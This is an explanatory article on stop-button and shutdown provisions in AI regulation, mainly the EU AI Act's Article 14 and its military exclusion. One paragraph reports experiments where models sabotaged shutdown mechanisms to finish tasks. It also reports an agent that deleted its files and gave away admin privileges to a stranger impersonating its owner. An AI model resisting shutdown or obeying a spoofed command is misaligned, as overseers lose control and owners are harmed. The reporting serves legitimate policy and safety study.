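# Stop-Button and Shutdown Provisions in AI Regulation and Their Military Exclusions

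## What it means to require that an AI system can be stopped

A stop provision is a rule or pledge that somebody must be able to interrupt, suspend or shut down an artificial-intelligence system. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for a "stop" button in certain high-risk systems. California's legislature passed another stop provision in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. Two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, and the companies that build the most capable models have made their own pledges. Lawmakers wrote most of these texts with civilian products in mind. Some contain a military exclusion, a clause that exempts military, defence, national-security or federal government activity.

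Stop provisions with legal force are still rare. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks from the United States, Europe and Asia and found a binding requirement in only seven. Three of those seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system while it is running. The other four suspend a service or restrict its use. Even the binding rules are hard to compare, because "stop" and "shutdown" refer to several different acts, which different people can carry out.

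### Five actions under one name

| Action | What ends | What can carry on | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting one running system | The activity of one system in use | Other copies, and anything the system has already set in motion | The operator at the controls, or the deployer (the body that uses the system) |
| Stopping inference for all users | All output from a model on the servers concerned | Copies of the model on other servers | The developer or the data-centre owner; a government, by order |
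| Ending a training run | The making or improving of a model | Models that already exist | The developer or the data-centre owner; a government, by order |
| Cutting one user's access | One customer's use | Service to everyone else | The developer or the deployer |
| Withdrawing a product from the market | Supply, and sometimes use | Units in use, if the order does not reach them | The provider (the body that develops the system and puts it on the market), or a government |

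Interrupting one running system is the kind of stop most like pressing a button on a machine, but it is less simple with software. An AI agent, for example, is a language model connected to tools such as a browser, an email account or a company database. The model only produces output, and a separate program reads that output and carries out the actions it specifies. Perez concludes that whoever controls the program can halt the agent by ordinary means, such as revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

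An AI system can be halted in at least six places: the model, its interfaces to tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. Different firms often control these, and a halt at one can leave the others running. For example, the program may switch to another tool if the deployer cuts one off, and instructions the model has already issued may still be carried out after the developer stops it. None of these halts recalls a message already sent or reverses a payment already made.

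A capable agent may also resist being stopped. Perez reports experiments in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some of the models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. Those set-ups were stylised, and a different benchmark built from realistic, benign scenarios found a shutdown resistance rate near 16 percent. An agent may also obey a stop command from the wrong person. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. This failure is at least as worrying in a weapon, since an enemy would have good reason to forge the command. To address both problems, Perez proposes putting the stop in controls that the agent cannot alter and checking who is giving the order.

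Inference is the running of a trained model to produce outputs, and whoever runs the servers can stop it for all users at once. Anthropic did this with two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) recounts that the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for all customers. Access came back in stages, ending with worldwide service on 1 July.

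The stop took effect because Anthropic controlled access to the models. A model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) point out in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that preventing the use of weights becomes very hard once they reach the public or malicious actors. They treat control over training, inference (running a model) and post-training (further training that adapts a finished model) as separate capacities that a government might need. Ending training runs does little about a dangerous model that already exists.

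Developers do end or pause training themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Most of the delay lies in deciding whether to stop, since a research job's output halts within 35 seconds of the order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

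The owner of the data centre could also be the one to stop an AI system, since both training and inference need its machines. Barnett and colleagues judge that data-centre controls, such as kill switches for chips, face no technological hurdles, but they give controls built into the chips themselves their lowest grade for readiness. Perez found no legal instrument in force that names the servers, the processors or the power supply as a place to stop an AI system.

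Cutting off one user's access is the mildest of the five actions and probably the most routine. A Chinese technical document for chatbot services, for example, provides for suspending a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. Perez does not count such measures as stop provisions, because the system keeps running for everyone else. That reasoning makes sense for a consumer service but fits military customers less well, because the "one user" may be an entire defence ministry.

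Regulators and manufacturers can withdraw a product from the market, but this doesn't necessarily switch anything off. When the US road-safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the cars received a software update over the air and all stayed on the road. The US aviation regulator was much stricter in March 2019, when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second crash and before any finding of cause. Its order still let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing".

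### Safe states

Stopping a system can itself cause harm. A safe state is the condition the system must reach after a stop to avoid that harm. The EU AI Act borrows this idea in requiring that its stop button bring a system to a "halt in a safe state", but it leaves the term undefined, while industry has had to be more exact.

For machines, the usual reference is IEC 60204-1, an international standard for their electrical equipment, which sorts stops into three categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a maker of robot arms, describes them as follows:

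- Category 0: remove power immediately.
- Category 1: bring the machine to an orderly, controlled stop, then remove power.
- Category 2: bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on.

Only stop categories 0 and 1 may serve as a response to danger. Category 2 is for changes of operating mode, according to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the manufacturer wenglor. The same entry describes a category 1 stop as one in which the machine reaches its safe state before the power is cut. The category exists because some machines need power to stop well.

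Shutting down a machine can also disable what keeps it safe. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. In Perez's account, each step was a correct way to make a burning engine safe, but together they left nothing to maintain pressure in the air brakes. The air leaked out, and just before one in the morning the train began to roll. The derailment, fire and explosions killed forty-seven people. Regulators in Canada and the United States responded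 with rules on how to secure a train after it has stopped.

Engineers of automated vehicles face the same problem at speed, and they call the safe state the minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary for driving automation, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In one of its examples, a car has a failure at motorway speed and leaves the active lanes before it stops. In another, the main electrical supply fails and the vehicle uses backup power to reach the condition, rather than stopping because its power has been cut.

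Under *J3016*, the driver must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition at the lower levels of automation, while at the two highest levels the automated system must be able to do so alone.

The safest way to stop an automated vehicle depends on the situation. Connected Automated Driving's entry on the *minimal risk condition* gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull over to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might do best to halt on the spot. Similarly, under regulatory drafting text summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, but how it gets to that state can vary with the situation and the vehicle's capabilities.

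AI software has no agreed equivalent. An interrupted agent may leave a database half changed or scheduled tasks pending, and cutting the power may destroy logs that investigators need. Perez found no instrument that specifies the order of steps for such a stop.

### Three kinds of military AI

Military systems differ from one another in ways that matter for stopping, and three kinds cover most of the difficulties.

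An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. One example is a munition that circles an area until its sensors find a matching target, then dives on it. Stopping such a weapon means interrupting one running system, perhaps with only seconds to act and perhaps over a radio link that the enemy is jamming. Its safe state is not obvious either. A flying weapon cannot pull over as a car can, so somebody must decide in advance whether it should return, crash or disarm when stopped.

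A decision-support system proposes targets or courses of action to people, who then decide. The software may be easy to switch off, but dealing with its earlier output is harder. A list of proposed targets stays in circulation after the program has closed, as do messages that an AI agent has already sent.

A general-purpose model on a classified network is the same sort of model that the public uses for writing and programming, but it runs on a government network for secret information. Such a network is not connected to the public internet and is closed to outside staff. The developer can remotely stop inference or close an account for an ordinary customer, but it may be able to do neither on a classified network, where the government or whoever runs the servers may have practical control. These kinds of system can also overlap, since a general-purpose model can be the core of a decision-support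 system.

### Four questions for every provision

Perez assesses any arrangement for stopping a technology by asking what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. The last question matters most where an outsider, such as a passenger or a patient, might notice a danger before the experts do. For laws that may or may not apply to the armed forces, a question about exclusions is more useful, so the four questions for each provision are what must stop, who holds the control, what triggers it, and who is excluded.

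An escalator's emergency button must stop the stairs, anyone present may press it, a visible danger is the trigger, and nobody is excluded. AI provisions are seldom that clear. Whether a system has a means of being stopped is a separate question from whether someone has the authority to stop it, and either can be missing without the other. Perez had two language models classify incidents from a public database of AI harms and found that nothing had stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 cases retained. With deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, somebody could usually have stepped in but had no clear authority to do so, while with vehicles and robots, the means of stopping was mostly absent. This split is rough, since the two models initially agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent of cases. A database of public reports is also unlikely to hold much about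 classified military systems. Still, a weapon resembles a robot more than a deepfake, which suggests that legal authority to stop it would achieve little unless someone had also built the means.

Parties can disagree about what should trigger a shutdown even when the control works. Anthropic said the June 2026 order gave no details of the government's security concern. The company understood that the concern was a method of getting around one model's safeguards. It thought the method was too narrow to justify a recall, but complied.

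The question of exclusion can make the other three moot. A law may name the system, the person and the trigger precisely, but those provisions do not bind the force that fields the weapon if a military exclusion covers the use. Any requirement that the weapon can be stopped must then come from the force's own rules or its contracts with suppliers.

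## The EU AI Act's stop-button requirement

The EU AI Act's stop-button requirement is in Article 14, on human oversight. It is a single clause, the last in a list of five things that a human overseer must be able to do. The rest of the article and several others determine which products need a stop button and what pressing it must achieve. Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet, because a law of July 2026 postponed its first application date to 2 December 2027.

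### Which systems Article 14 covers

Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, which the Act identifies through two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, policing, border control and the supply of water and electricity. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws for goods such as medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before it goes on sale. The provider of an Annex III system can avoid the high-risk classification by showing that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

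Article 14 no longer applies directly to industrial machinery, where emergency stops are most familiar. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the 2026 amendments removed products covered by the EU's Machinery Regulation from the AI Act's direct application. The European Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. Article 2(3) excludes military, defence and national-security uses from the Act entirely. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is not a high-risk system in itself, but a product built on it can be.

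### What Article 14 requires

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, first requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. A provider therefore can't sell a system that nobody can control and leave the customer to hire a supervisor. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

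Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system before sale, "when technically feasible", specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. For a stop, the provider might wire a switch into the product or tell the deployer how to cut the system's network connection.

Neither form is much use if the system can bypass it. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), guidance from a German engineering association, tells providers to build in constraints that the system cannot override. Such constraints would help with the shutdown resistance that Perez describes. The Act, however, mentions them only in a recital, part of the preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own.

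The list of abilities comes in the fourth paragraph. The people overseeing the system must be able to:

- (a) understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

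Points (a) to (c) are about knowing when something has gone wrong. For software that only makes recommendations, point (d) may be enough, since a person can ignore bad advice without stopping the program. Point (e) matters most when the system acts by itself.

Point (e) allows a "similar procedure" in place of a stop button, so a system can comply without a physical button. Because the text says "or" between intervening and interrupting, a provider could argue that a way of adjusting the system is enough where a full halt would make little sense. The provision sets no time limit and doesn't specify what should prompt a stop, and the Act doesn't define "safe state". The control belongs to the people the deployer has assigned to oversight, and patients, passengers and job applicants have no right to use it.

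The list's opening qualifier weakens all five points, because overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". For a program that ranks job applications, a stop might mean halting the batch and holding back every rejection until a person has reviewed it. An authority would presumably expect much more of a system that helps keep a patient alive. Products this different require some flexibility, but this leaves the provider to judge first how good a stop function it must give its customers.

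The fifth paragraph adds a more specific safeguard for AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the system keeps running in the meantime. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

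### Who added the safe state

The Commission's original 2021 proposal required that overseers be able to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure, but it did not require the system to halt in a safe state. Under that wording, shutting off the locomotive above Lac-Mégantic would have counted as a successful stop, even though the train later rolled away.

The missing words came from the European Parliament, whose Legal Affairs Committee (2022) proposed in a September opinion that the procedure must allow the system "to come to a halt in a safe state". Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was the rapporteur responsible for drafting the committee's text. In December, the Council of the EU (2022) agreed the national governments' common position, in which the sentence still ended at "similar procedure". The full Parliament adopted the committee's sentence in June 2023,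 including a misplaced comma after "interrupt", and negotiators kept the reference to a safe state in the final text.

Parliament's sentence also contained an exception, which would have lifted the requirement where human interference "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance" of the system, judged by the state of the art. The risk exception is reasonable, since a badly timed intervention can be worse than none. The performance exception could have made the requirement meaningless, because stopping a system nearly always harms its performance. The final text is stricter because it omits both, although a provider can still make some of the same arguments under "appropriate and proportionate". Parliament and the Council had both added "proportionate" to a draft that contained only "appropriate".

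Article 14 omits two other changes Parliament wanted that are relevant to stopping a system. One would have made protecting the environment an aim of human oversight, alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The other would have put overseers in a position to "allow for thorough investigation after an incident". This would have been useful for AI agents, because an abrupt shutdown can destroy their logs. The Act does require high-risk systems to record events, but in a separate article that does not address how a system stops.

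### Duties and powers to stop a system

Article 14 gives an overseer the means to stop a system but does not oblige anyone to stop it. Other provisions of the Act contain the duties and powers to act.

| Article | Who acts | When | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | The deployer | It has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk | Suspends use and informs the provider and the authorities |
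| 20 | The provider | It has reason to think that the system breaks the Act | Corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls the system |
| 79 | A national market surveillance authority | It finds that a risky system breaks the Act | Orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system |
| 93 | The Commission | A general-purpose model breaks the rules or raises serious concerns | Requests that the provider fix, restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

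Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority may be the most valuable of the three, because it was often missing in the incidents Perez surveyed. The article provides for this authority only within the deployer's organisation, not for outsiders who discover the harm.

Suspending use is a bigger step than pressing the stop button, because the deployer has to keep the system off until it has dealt with the risk. An operator who presses the button might restart the system ten minutes later if the problem has passed. The Commission's 2021 draft also required deployers to interrupt use after any serious incident or malfunction. The final version requires them to report a serious incident immediately, but requires suspension only when there is a risk.

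Article 20 requires providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a faulty system. The 2021 draft listed correcting, withdrawing and recalling, and the Council kept that list, but Parliament added disabling. Withdrawal, as the Act defines it, only keeps further copies from reaching the market, so it does not affect systems already in use. Recall covers getting systems back, taking them out of service or disabling them. Disabling suits software that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can switch it off for everyone at once. The company may be unable to switch off a copy on a customer's isolated network.

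Article 79, unlike Article 14, sets a deadline. The authority decides how long the operator has to comply, up to 15 working days. That limit is reasonable for a recall but too long for an emergency.

Article 93 is the only one of these powers aimed at general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and accept binding commitments in place of an order. If the provider refuses a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can impose fines up to the same ceiling for breaches of the high-risk rules, including Article 14. But the Act does not require a general-purpose model to have a stop button, so the Commission would depend on whatever means the provider had.

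### The postponement and the unfinished standard

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed Article 14. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives its publication date as 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for Annex III systems had been due to start less than a week after that, on 2 August. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

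The high-risk rules generally apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private company could therefore buy a system in 2027 and run it for years without a stop mechanism that meets Article 14.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it. Because Article 14(4)(e) is so vague, the standard may matter more in practice than the law.

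In February 2026, VDE expected a single standard, EN 18229-1, to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. By May, the draft of that standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging. Human oversight became Part 3, which DIN, the German standards body, published as a draft on 7 August, with a public enquiry until 7 October 2026. The quality management standard was further along and took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

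The oversight draft covers several matters that Article 14 leaves open. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on the "reaction timeframe", on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and on testing for automation bias. It also lists "safe state transition" as a separate function, alongside disregarding, overriding and reversing an output.

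The draft sorts oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. Retrospective review might suit a system that scores loan applications, where a bank can correct a wrong refusal a week later. But it can't stop anything in progress, so a physical system with no other oversight would hardly satisfy point (e).

The draft oversight standard could become final quickly. In 2025 the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, decided to let some drafts skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry goes well, in order to speed up AI standards. The drafters then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the oversight standard takes this route, a company could rely on the first edition before the drafters have dealt with objections to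 it.

### An example: AI in a water network

Suppose a city's water utility uses AI to forecast demand, control its pumps and valves, and keep the pressure in its pipes within safe limits. Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and the Act's preamble gives monitoring water pressure as an example. An AI that only reduced the utility's electricity bill might not be covered. The software company is the provider, the utility is the deployer, and the overseer is the operator on shift in the control room.

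A faulty sensor reports low pressure in one district. The AI speeds up the pumps to compensate, and the real pressure climbs towards the point where old pipes burst. The operator sees that the pressure reading doesn't match the flow figures and presses the stop button.

The button should block the AI's commands to the equipment but keep the pumps running. A conventional controller would then bring the pumps gradually to a preset speed, and the operator could adjust them by hand. If all the pumps stopped at once, the sudden change in flow could send a surge through the pipes and burst them anyway. Once the pressure dropped, dirty groundwater could seep in through leaks, and hospitals and fire hydrants could lose their supply. None of the three stop categories for machines quite fits this arrangement, because the pumps have to keep turning.

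The stop must cancel the AI's pending commands. If the AI has already scheduled a valve to close at noon, halting the AI at eleven leaves that command in place. The conventional controller must also ignore the faulty sensor, or it will repeat the AI's mistake.

Checking the paperwork is the easiest way to test compliance. An inspector could confirm that the stop button exists, that the instructions explain it and that the utility has assigned trained people to use it. These checks would reveal a missing button, but they would not show whether the button is useful in practice.

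Testers could test the stop by connecting the AI to a simulated network and pressing the button at difficult moments, such as during peak demand, just after a main has burst, or while the link to a pumping station is down. They would measure how long the AI kept sending commands, how long the pressure took to settle, and whether the pressure left the safe range before settling.

The operators need testing too. Testers could give them ordinary shifts on the simulator, introduce faults without warning, and count how many the operators catch in time. They should also count how often the operators stop a healthy system. The time available depends on the network. If the pressure would reach the bursting point in four minutes, and the conventional controller needs one minute to bring it under control, the operator has three minutes to notice the fault, understand it and act. Some faults on an electricity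 grid leave less than a second, which is too little time for an operator to press a button, so protection against them has to be automatic.

Article 14 does not specify which of these tests a provider must carry out. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points to standards then under development, including the European framework and the international ISO/IEC CD 42105, as guides for compliance testing. Providers of Annex III systems outside biometrics assess their own compliance before sale, with no outside body involved, so unless a standard specifies the tests, the company selling the pump software decides how thoroughly to test its stop function.

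### Whether overseers would press the button

Even a well-made stop button depends on somebody deciding to use it. Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, who complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about AI once a person is watching it. He worries most that overseers will rely on the system's recommendation rather than their own judgement. Overseers can also wrongly distrust a system that is right.

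Time pressure should make over-reliance worse, because a hurried overseer will tend to accept an AI's output rather than take the time to check it. Rare faults add to the problem. If the water utility's system raises twenty alarms a month and nineteen are false, an operator who investigates them all may reasonably start to assume that the next one is false too. Operators also have an incentive not to stop the system, because a needless stop is plainly their doing, whereas they can partly blame the machine for a missed fault.

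Judging Article 14 would require knowing how often a trained overseer with a working stop button fails to press it, which Perez's incident survey doesn't show.

Point (b) of Article 14 deals with automation bias, and Article 26 requires overseers to have training, but these provisions only partly address the problem. Knowing about a bias does not remove it, and Walter doubts that training always works, since expertise in a job may not carry over to judging an AI's advice. Judges, for example, have long legal training, but Walter says there is little research on what would improve their judgement of such advice. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, says in Andrews's article that training will be hard to make effective if nobody can understand how the system reaches its decisions.

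Article 14 treats human oversight as one safeguard among several. It describes oversight as particularly important for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and risk management. A provider can also make the overseer's job easier by designing the system to raise fewer and better alarms, or to move to its safe state by itself when nobody responds in time.

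Testers can measure whether that is enough for a particular product, as with the operators on the simulator, so the draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias is promising. Article 14 itself sets no pass mark, so a provider could find that its overseers miss half of the planted faults and still argue that its oversight was "appropriate and proportionate".

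## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military, defence and national security uses

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes from the AI Act, so the stop-button requirement does not apply to them. The exclusion depends on what a system is used for, regardless of who uses it. The Act can therefore cover some of an army's software and exclude a private contractor's. This test is easy to apply to a purpose-built weapon but much harder to apply to software that both armies and civilians use.

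### The wording of Article 2(3)

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition, *Article 2 Scope*, sets out the exclusion's three paragraphs in full. Under the first, the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' legal powers over national security. A government keeps those powers when it gives national security work to somebody else, such as a company that runs surveillance software for an intelligence service.

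The middle paragraph matters most for weapons. It excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or ...". Placing on the market means the first supply in the EU, and putting into service means supply for first use, including a developer's own use. Because the text names these steps separately, the exclusion must be assessed separately for each. A company's sale of a system can therefore fall under the Act even though an army's use of the same system does not. The paragraph also covers use "with or without modification", so an army can alter a civilian product without bringing its own use under the Act.

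The last paragraph of Article 2(3) exempts AI systems that stay outside the EU when their output is used in the EU exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act normally applies to foreign providers and deployers if their system's output is used in the EU, so that companies can't avoid the law by moving their servers. Without the exemption, an American firm that used AI in Virginia to analyse satellite images for the Polish army might have to comply.

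The scope of the exclusion depends on the word "exclusively". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret it to mean that any additional civilian purpose, including policing, brings a system under the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle the point. They also use the Court's definition of national security, which centres on protecting the essential functions of the state and includes preventing terrorism. Road safety and the running of the courts fall outside it. Police work remains under the Act even when it concerns threats to public security, as do the activities of Europol and of Frontex, the EU's border agency.

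Armies also do work that isn't military. A defence ministry that uses AI to shortlist applicants for civilian office jobs is probably not pursuing a military purpose, and the Act lists hiring as high-risk. An army that uses its targeting software to find flood survivors may also come under the Act, because the preamble treats humanitarian work as a non-military purpose. The guidelines discuss neither situation, so a ministry would have to judge for itself which of its uses have a military purpose.

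### The reasons in recital 24

*Recital 24* in the Act's preamble, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains the exclusion. It relies on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. For military and defence uses, it adds that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework", particularly where lethal force is involved.

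The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds every EU member state, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack on learning that the target is not military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. This duty is stricter in one respect than Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not specify when an overseer must stop the system. But the Protocol regulates the conduct of an attack and does not require manufacturers to fit weapons with an abort control. A state must review the legality of any new weapon it acquires, and its lawyers could ask about such a control during that review.

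Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, doubt that the law of war restrains armies enough. Enforcement of that law comes years later, if at all, and does little for the victims. A product-safety rule applies earlier because it requires the manufacturer to build in the control before anyone uses the product.

Recital 24's argument that international law is the more appropriate framework is weaker for ordinary software. The recital also applies this argument to "other AI systems" in military and defence activities, which could include a program that schedules aircraft maintenance. The Geneva Conventions provide little guidance on whether a mechanic can override such a program.

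### How the exclusion widened

The Commission's 2021 draft excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Its preamble narrowed this to uses under the exclusive remit of the EU's Common Foreign and Security Policy. The exclusion did not mention national security.

Slovenia, which chaired the Council of the EU in the second half of 2021, proposed adding the exclusion for national security. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law that seven other civil-society groups endorsed, opposed a blanket exemption. It argued that nobody can identify a technology in advance as serving national security alone. It cited Pegasus, spyware nominally meant for national security that governments allegedly also used for law enforcement and abused.

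In December 2022 the Council's common position extended the exclusion to defence, to private as well as public bodies, and to output from systems abroad, and it dropped the word "exclusively". Parliament kept the Commission's shorter sentence in June 2023. The final text follows the Council's version on most points but restores "exclusively".

The most important change for borrowed technology is that the final wording applies the exclusion to each use separately, so an army's use of a borrowed civilian system falls outside the Act. Under the 2021 wording, such a system would probably have stayed within the Act, because it was not developed exclusively for military purposes and its civilian owner still used it.

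The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou traces the exclusion's wording to similar language in member states' 2021 position on the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed law on the confidentiality of communications that never passed (*The AI Act National Security Exception*, Verfassungsblog, 2024).

### Four test cases

The table applies the final wording to four systems. The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules.

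| System | Does the stop-button duty apply? | Who must comply | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone built only for an army | No | Nobody | Never, unless its use changes |
| A civilian system an army borrows | Yes for the product, if it is high-risk; no for the army's use | The provider | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| A military system later used by police | Yes, if the police use is high-risk | The police force | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2030 for some older systems |
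| A general-purpose model sold to both | Not for the model; yes for a high-risk product built on it, unless the product is solely military | The product's provider | No date for the model; 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 for the product |

The army drone is the clearest case, since it is sold and used exclusively for military purposes. But deleting Article 2(3) would not by itself require the drone to have a stop button, because Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems and Annex III has no category for weapons. A drone that identified people by their faces might qualify under biometrics, but one that homed in on tanks would not. To cover weapons generally, legislators would also have to add them to the high-risk list.

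Suppose an airport uses facial recognition cameras, and the army borrows the software to look for saboteurs around a base. Because the software company sold a civilian product, it has to build in a way to stop it. The army receives this stop function but does not have to train anyone to use it, and could even remove it. Ordinarily, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, but that rule does not apply to a purely military use. If the army later returned the altered software, the airport would need to restore the stop function before using the software again.

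The borrowed software may also lack a compliant stop function because it falls under the exemption for systems already on the market. That exemption covers later copies of an unchanged design, so a company that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling that version to private customers for years.

Critics worry most about military systems that pass to the police. Suppose a police force acquires army drones that follow people and identify them by their faces. Recital 24 makes the force responsible because it is using the system for a new purpose, and the European Commission expects it to check compliance before it starts. The force would have to make sure that the drones can halt in a safe state, probably with help from a manufacturer that never had to design for this. Identifying people at a distance by their faces is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but some police uses, such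 as filming a traffic jam, are not.

The date when the rules start to apply to police is less certain. If the force begins using the drones before 2 December 2027, it probably has until 2 August 2030 to comply, the deadline for older systems intended for public authorities. If it begins in 2028 with drones that the army bought in 2026, it probably does not get this extension, because the army's purchase was outside the Act and the police force's first use is what counts. The force could still claim the extension on the grounds that the drones are older than the rules. The rule on older systems does not mention a move from military to civilian use, so a court may have to decide.

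Constantino and van der Linden ask what guarantees compliance in such a case, and what happens if the new user ignores the rules. National regulators can order a non-compliant system off the market, but each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined, so a police force might face no fine.

The Act's stop-button duty does not apply to a general-purpose model, whoever the customer is, because the model is not a high-risk system in itself. It is also unclear whether the military exclusion covers such models, since Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems", while the Act's exemption for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models". A company that sells the same model to businesses and a defence ministry therefore keeps its other duties as a model provider. Under Article 93, the Commission could ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model. It probably could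 not use this power to end the ministry's access, because Article 2(3) also protects governments' powers over national security.

A different rule applies to a finished product built on the model. The Commission gives the example of a company that offers remote face recognition for both law enforcement and national security. The company must make the product comply, although an intelligence agency's own use of it remains excluded. Both customers would then receive a product with a stop function. The company could avoid this by making a separate edition solely for national security, but Vogiatzoglou doubts that doing so would be profitable. If so, civilian rules could put stop functions into some of the software that armies buy, but not into weapons, which have no civilian customers.

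### The dispute over national security

The legal objection to the exclusion rests mainly on *La Quadrature du Net*, a judgment of October 2020 about governments that made telecommunications companies store customers' data for security purposes. The Court of Justice held that a national measure is not exempt from EU law merely because it aims to protect national security. Vogiatzoglou reads the judgment to mean that the national-security exception covers only what the state does itself, and that EU law applies once a government imposes obligations on companies. The exclusion in Article 2(3), however, applies regardless of what type of entity carries out the work. She concludes that the exclusion arguably conflicts with the Court's case law, which would take precedence over the Act.

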